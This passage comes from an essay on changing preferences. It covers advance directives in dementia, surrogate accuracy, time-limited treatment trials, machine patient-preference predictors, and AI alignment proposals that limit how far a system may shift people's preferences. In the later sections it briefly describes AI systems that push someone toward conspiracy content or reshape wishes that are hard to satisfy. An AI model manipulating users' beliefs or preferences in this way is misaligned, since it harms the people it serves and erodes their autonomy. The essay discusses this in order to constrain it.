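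Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two apart. Elster's account suggests giving people the lost option back. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as someone lowers the branch, it probably dismissed them because it couldn't reach them. This test isn't conclusive, since a man can be glad of a cure without having been wrong to enjoy his life before it. It also helps to know whether people understand the alternatives, whether they can name good things in their new life, and whether anyone gains from keeping them satisfied. A medical examination could have shown whether the widows were as healthy as they said.

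These checks work poorly for Margo. Nobody can give her back her old abilities, and she can't compare her present life with her earlier one. Wijsbek and Nys think this is why dementia differs from using a wheelchair. The wheelchair user reconsiders his values and revises them, but they quote a phrase saying that a person with severe dementia doesn't "have enough mind left to change". They conclude that Margo's old values remain in force because she never revoked them. But her enjoyment can count in favour of keeping her alive even if it isn't a considered judgment on her old values, just as a child's happiness counts though the child has never compared it with anything else.

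## Ways of eliciting values that allow for change

Margo's case is hard because her doctors have an old answer and no way to get a new one. Such cases would be rarer if doctors and families relied less on answers given years earlier. Sudore and Fried (2010) argue in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning* that planning should mainly prepare patients and families to make decisions with doctors when they are needed, rather than collect the decisions beforehand.

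### Preparing people to decide at the time

One example is a patient with lung cancer who has refused ventilation and then develops acute heart failure, which a short time on a ventilator could reverse. The patient may not have meant the refusal for this situation. A relative who knows why the patient refused can help a doctor work out whether it applies.

The preparation has three steps, which a doctor can spread over several visits. First, the patient chooses a surrogate to decide for them, and the doctor checks that this person is willing. The patient then talks about illnesses they have had or seen in others, and what they would hope for and fear in a similar situation. Finally, the patient says how far the surrogate may depart from these wishes. As the patient's health changes, the doctor discusses their hopes and fears with them again.

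This approach works best for lasting changes and changes that come from new information. It works less well for fluctuation, because a yearly conversation can fall on a patient's bad day just as a form can. Some of the suggested wording could also hide a change, because the doctor reminds the patient of an earlier answer ("In the past, you told me that...") before asking whether it still holds.

Sudore and Fried left the question of whether the steps lead to better decisions to later research. Sudore's team later built PREPARE, a website with similar aims. In a 2017 trial with 414 veterans, 35% of those who used it alongside an easy-to-read directive had new planning documents on file after nine months, compared with 25% of those who received only the directive. This result concerns paperwork, which the approach was supposed to make less central. Murali and colleagues, who found much instability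 in seriously ill patients' wishes, also recommend preparing for decisions made in real time. Their review gives a good reason to distrust old records, but it did not test whether preparation works better.

The approach also depends on having a surrogate to prepare. According to Sudore and Fried, up to 76% of patients will be unable to take part in some or all of their decisions at the end of life, so surrogates do much of the decision-making. Patients who have nobody to name may still need a written record.

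### The dispute over advance care planning

In 2021 the palliative-care physicians R. Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that decades of research had not shown that planning leads to the care patients want. Planning works only if patients know what they would want in an imagined future, someone records it correctly, the record reaches the ward, and doctors and relatives follow it. If a process had eight independent steps that each worked 90% of the time, the whole process would work only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Morrison and his colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on conversations held when patients and families face an actual decision.

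Defenders of planning replied that critics were judging it by too few outcomes. A 2021 review by Ryan McMahan, Ismael Tellez and Sudore found that planning usually improved communication in trials, but results were mixed on whether care matched patients' goals. One of the more favourable trials, by Karen Detering and colleagues in Melbourne (2010), followed 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over. Among the 56 who died within six months, wishes were both known and followed for 86% of those who had received planning and 30% of the rest. Relatives of the patients who had received planning also had fewer symptoms of stress, anxiety and depression.

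The first result may again reflect better records rather than different care. The effect on relatives is harder to dismiss. It could also persist when patients' preferences change a good deal, since a daughter may find it easier to decide after talking to her mother even if her mother's answers have changed. The two sides are closer than the title of Morrison's article suggests. Both want better conversations at the time of the decision, and they disagree mainly about whether earlier conversations improve them.

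### Trying a treatment for a few days

A time-limited trial lets doctors postpone part of the decision. In the version Timothy Quill and Robert Holloway described in 2011, doctors and the patient or family agree to use a treatment for a set period and decide in advance which signs count as improvement or decline. A patient might have four days on a ventilator, with a plan to continue if she needs less oxygen and to switch to comfort care if her kidneys fail.

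A time-limited trial of treatment addresses wishes that depend on an inaccurate forecast, because neither the doctor nor the patient has to guess in advance how the patient will respond. If she wakes up, she can say whether she would go through it again. The trial also gives a passing low mood time to lift. But many patients never recover enough to speak during the trial, so someone else still has to make the decision at the end.

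The main evidence concerns how hospitals behave. Dong Chang, Thanh Neville and colleagues (2021) trained intensive-care doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals to use time-limited trials with critically ill patients who had advanced disease. After the training, formal family meetings were held for 96% of patients, up from 60%. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 days to 7.4, and the share who died in hospital stayed at 58%. The study compared patients before and after the training, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to these results. Shorter stays without a higher death rate are encouraging, but they don't show that patients received the care they wanted.

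A trial of treatment isn't neutral between treating and not treating. Someone who refuses a ventilator because she dreads being on one would still spend several days on it. Relatives may also find it harder to stop a treatment than not to start it, whatever they agreed on the first day.

### How much freedom to give a surrogate

A patient can partly answer the question about authority by saying in advance how strictly others should follow her wishes. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override their directives if overriding them seemed to be in the patient's best interests. The answers varied too much for any single rule about old directives to suit everyone. Thirty-nine per cent wanted to give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

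Sudore and Fried suggest asking about particular conflicts, such as what should happen if a patient wants to die at home but the family can't manage the care. They would also ask whether there are decisions the surrogate must never change. Clear answers to questions like these would have made the task much easier for Mrs Cornel's doctor. Surrogates benefit too, because many feel guilty when they can't honour a wish that the patient never gave them permission to set aside.

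The answer about leeway is itself a stated preference, and it may change or depend on the wording. It is still useful because surrogates and doctors can use it to decide what to do when a patient's other answers have changed. It doesn't show what the patient would want now, and surrogates are not especially good at judging that. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier discussions didn't help. In an experiment that Peter Ditto's team published in 2001, older patients completed directives and in some cases discussed them with their surrogates, but neither the directives nor the discussions improved the surrogates' predictions.

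Surrogates may partly be reporting what they would want for themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 people. Each person read about two unconscious 85-year-olds with sudden, severe illnesses, one with dementia and one without, and said whether each patient's surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. They recommended it for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of those with dementia. People who wanted such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it.

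With no other information, it can be reasonable to use one's own wishes as a guide to a stranger's. The results for patients who had requested treatment in a directive are more troubling. Among them, the gap between patients with and without dementia was 18.6 percentage points, almost the same as the 18.3 points overall, so a written request did not narrow it. Participants may have thought that dementia made the request out of date, or that life with dementia was not worth prolonging. They were also judging short stories that didn't give the patient's chance of survival or quality of life, and a real daughter would know far more. The researchers recommend choosing a surrogate whose values are close to one's own, which would make projection less harmful even if surrogates continued to do it.

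### Predicting the answer by machine

If relatives are right only two times in three, a statistical model might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment wishes. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient who can't speak would probably choose.

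*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of the person's attitudes. All three predicted better than participants' partners did, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time.

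That is clearly better than partners did in the same sample, but only slightly above the 68% in the earlier studies of surrogates. How impressive either figure is depends on how evenly people are divided. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. At 68%, they do better than a coin toss, but for a treatment that nearly everyone refuses, always predicting refusal would be more accurate.

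Critics also object to inferring a patient's wish from people who share her age or religion, because those traits are not her reasons for wanting a treatment. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as her messages, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. A surrogate could then ask the model what she would want.

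Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for this idea. If the patient's writings contain evidence of what she would want, people can read it directly, with more context than a model's answer would preserve. If they contain none, the model will still produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. The second case is more worrying because an answer in the patient's own style may persuade a distressed relative that it has her authority.

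The first half is less convincing. Evidence can be spread over thousands of messages, none of which mentions a ventilator, and nobody in an intensive-care waiting room has time to read them all. A safer design might have the system find the relevant passages and show them with their dates. The family could then see that a remark about "never wanting machines" was fifteen years old, or that the patient made it just after a funeral. A model trained on everything at once could easily blend that remark with what she said last month. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which supports the personalised predictor, emphasises that the current alternative is also poor, because surrogates are often inaccurate and find the responsibility very stressful.

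Tests of language models against individual people's answers have been limited. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that models such as GPT-4 can predict average choices with about 70% accuracy when patients' preferences are similar, but that it is unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients created from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each answered 48 questions about treatments that varied in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Artificial patients make it easy to check whether a model can pick up a pattern of trade-offs, but their preferences don't change over time, as real patients' preferences can after they leave hospital.

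In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen participants in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, trained an agent based on GPT-4o to represent them. They then considered resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, in which their relatives disagreed. The agent agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Participants had given the agent their preferences in the same session, so the result is better evidence that it can apply recent answers than that it can predict what people will want when they are old from what they said when they were younger. Some of the situations may also have been easy, since most people would probably want resuscitation during a treatable infection.

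Six of the fifteen could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, which helps explain the appeal of such a tool. Participants suggested uses ranging from helping them explore their wishes to acting as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. If an advocate helps a person state and revise their wishes while they are well, the person can correct it, which avoids much of Marchegiani's objection.

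### Testing a predictor when the answers move

Researchers usually call a prediction correct if it matches what the person said in a survey, but a doctor needs to know what the person would want when treatment becomes necessary. If the person's answer has changed by then, a prediction can match the survey and still be wrong.

Suppose there are two possible answers, a predictor matches the recorded one with probability a, and the person gives the same answer later with probability s. If the predictor is no more likely to be wrong about people who change than about people who don't, then

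accuracy on later answers = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The last term covers people whose first answer differed from the prediction but who later changed to match it. The table assumes that 80% of people repeat their answer, which is close to the one-month rate in the American cancer study.

| Predictor | Matches the recorded answer | Matches the later answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical surrogate | 68% | 61% |
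| Best Swiss model | 71% | 62% |
| A much better model | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect copy of the record | 100% | 80% |

When people's wishes change, the accuracy gaps between predictors narrow. The much better model's lead over the surrogate falls from 22 points to 13, so a study that tests predictions against later answers needs more people to detect the same improvement. In practice, people with firm wishes are probably both less likely to change them and easier to predict, so the good models would lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

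To test this properly, researchers would need to train a predictor on people's answers, ask the same people again months later, and report how well each person's early answers predicted their later ones. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 74% reflects a poor model or people who changed their minds. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for ignoring time, setting and relationships, and considers how to design one for patients with severe brain injuries, whose doctors often have to decide quickly. Even repeated interviews can't provide a current answer from someone who has permanently lost capacity.

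A model trained on repeated answers might learn how wishes usually change, for instance that people who refuse treatment just after leaving hospital often want it again within a year. This would help it account for fluctuating wishes, but its predictions could conflict with a patient's own advance directive. Suppose a woman has refused a feeding tube in her directive, and a well-tested model gives a 70% chance that she would now accept one. On the evidentiary view, which Dworkin rejected, her doctors have reason to follow the model. On his view, the directive is a decision, while the prediction is only a fact about her, however accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* takes a middle position, in which predictions are only one component of the decision.

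### Reasons, repeated questions and confirmation

Developers of AI systems can usually ask people again, unlike a doctor whose patient is unconscious. The simplest option is to repeat some questions. If 500 of a developer's 10,000 comparisons are repeats, and raters agree with themselves about 75% of the time, the margin of error on that figure is about 4 points. The developer can then estimate how much of the disagreement in the data comes from raters who waver. Separating wavering from lasting change would take more rounds, and many raters will have left by then.

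Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their answers. If people are still forming a view, they suggest giving them more cases and learning from the later answers. If people have settled on a complex way of judging, they suggest showing them where their answers to the same case conflicted. A participant could then say that one answer was a slip, or that both patients seemed equally deserving.

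Choice blindness makes stated reasons hard to trust, since people fluently explain choices they never made. In the kidney study, participants who finished all five sessions also ranked the features and described how they had decided, and these accounts sometimes differed from the models fitted to their choices. A reason is more useful if it predicts new choices. Someone who says she now cares more about patients' children should favour parents more often in cases she hasn't seen. If she doesn't, she probably came up with the explanation after the fact.

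Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman base their method on people's reasons in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion. It keeps asking what they would pay attention to in making a good choice, and writes the result on a "values card". Other participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers form a network called the moral graph, which gives more weight to the values that people judge wiser.

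This method treats some changes as improvements and lets participants judge which ones. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. But feeling well represented doesn't show that a second interview would produce the same card. The chatbot also drafts the card, so it may help create the value it is supposed to record. People who read about someone else's change may call it wiser because they already hold the later view, just as the converted Bob would.

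Confirmation before an irreversible act is a more modest remedy. If an old answer has a probability p of still being right, acting on a wrong one would cost L, and asking again would cost c and give the right answer, it is worth asking when

(1 − p) × L > c

With p at 0.8 and c at 1, asking is clearly worthwhile when a mistake would mean a loss of 100, because the expected loss from not asking is 20. If the act can be undone at a loss of 2, the expected loss is only 0.4, so the system may as well act without asking. The timing of the question also matters. An instant "Are you sure?", like the confirmation window in the kidney study, mainly catches slips. To avoid acting on a passing mood, a system has to wait long enough for the mood to pass.

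Kanwal and Tran propose a related principle, which they call empowerment. The less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep the person's options open. This makes sense for decisions such as deleting files or selling a house. In intensive care, however, it tends to favour treatment, because death closes every option, and that would harm the people who most fear being kept alive.

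### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some researchers would stop treating preferences as the main target of alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We expect a doctor to explain the options, check that a patient understands them and refuse some requests, whatever the patient prefers at the time. An AI assistant or tutor could have similar duties.

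Roles protect people from a system that follows every passing wish or learns to change wishes that are hard to satisfy, but they don't remove the need to find out what people want. A good doctor has a duty to respect patients' wishes, and the dispute about Margo is over which wishes that duty covers. Negotiated standards also go out of date, and people with little power may have little say in them.

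Rodemann and colleagues want developers to rely more on principles stated in advance and less on observed behaviour. They argue that people are fairly good at agreeing on rational rules but bad at following them. One example is a method of asking questions that ensures the answers are transitive. If a patient prefers home to a ward and a ward to intensive care, the system infers that she prefers home to intensive care instead of asking her.

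Inferring some preferences from others saves questions, but it can hide instability that a developer ought to know about. The patient with three moods would usually choose home over a ward and a ward over intensive care. The system would record that she prefers home to intensive care, although she would choose intensive care over home two days in three. The developer can't use transitivity to decide which of her rankings to use, because each of them is transitive.

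Rodemann and colleagues' evidence for stated principles comes from a comparison of two ways of choosing each next word from a language model. One did better on a measure of how closely its text resembled human writing. The other did better on a measure that combined coherence and variety, and 66% of human judgments favoured it for coherence. They take this as support for setting the standard in advance. But they relied on people's stated preferences to show that it was the better standard, and a rule for judging prose has little bearing on a conflict of values. They also acknowledge the opposing case, that training on human feedback can make smaller, cheaper models perform well on clearly defined tasks. They also suggest inspecting and correcting models after deployment, which would let developers respond to changes as long as someone keeps looking for them.

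Kanwal and Tran keep people's well-being as the goal but limit how a system may change them along the way. They propose five constraints, of which keeping options open is one. The others are:

- The system should not cause lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
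- The system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.

Together, these constraints can distinguish two cases that scores alone could not, because showing Bob conspiracy content makes his beliefs less accurate and nudging Diana to exercise does not. Each constraint has gaps on its own. Requiring the person to endorse the change in hindsight would not rule out Bob's conversion, since he endorses it when he looks back. Checking for inner conflict would miss the fox that has stopped wanting the grapes, since it has none. The rule about beliefs covers only factual errors, so it would not stop a system from gradually changing someone's religion or politics with accurate but one-sided information.

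The limit on influence is the most precise of the five. At each step, the system compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. The gap must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget. Suppose preferences run from 0 to 100, the maximum gap is 10 and the budget is 50. A 9-point shift that lasts five steps is allowed because it uses only 45 of the budget, but a 4-point shift that lasts twenty steps is ruled out because it would use 80. The budget can therefore rule out a small, lasting change while allowing a larger one that fades, even though the person may have thought through the lasting change.

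Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum gap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula measures distance from the baseline. A sudden jump of 9 points would pass, while a drift of one point per step would fail by the eleventh step. Using expected preferences also hides risk. If a system were equally likely to push someone 40 points in either direction, the expected change would be zero and both limits would allow it. Better formulas could fix these problems, but applying them would still require a system to estimate people's beliefs and values continually, at a serious loss of privacy.

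Someone also has to choose the baseline, the budget and the standard for factual error. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a tutoring system with a human teacher, because a student who learned nothing would be a poor baseline. They accept that in cases of addiction or discrimination, leaving a person's preferences alone may preserve the harm. In practice, the developer would make most of these choices unless a regulator or the users had a say.

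Users could make some of these decisions themselves, much as Sudore and Fried ask patients to decide how much leeway a surrogate has. On a good day, Diana could tell her trainer that it may nudge her when she is tired but must never try to change her views about her weight. She would need a way to change those instructions later, and the trainer would need a rule for handling changes that it had itself encouraged her to request.
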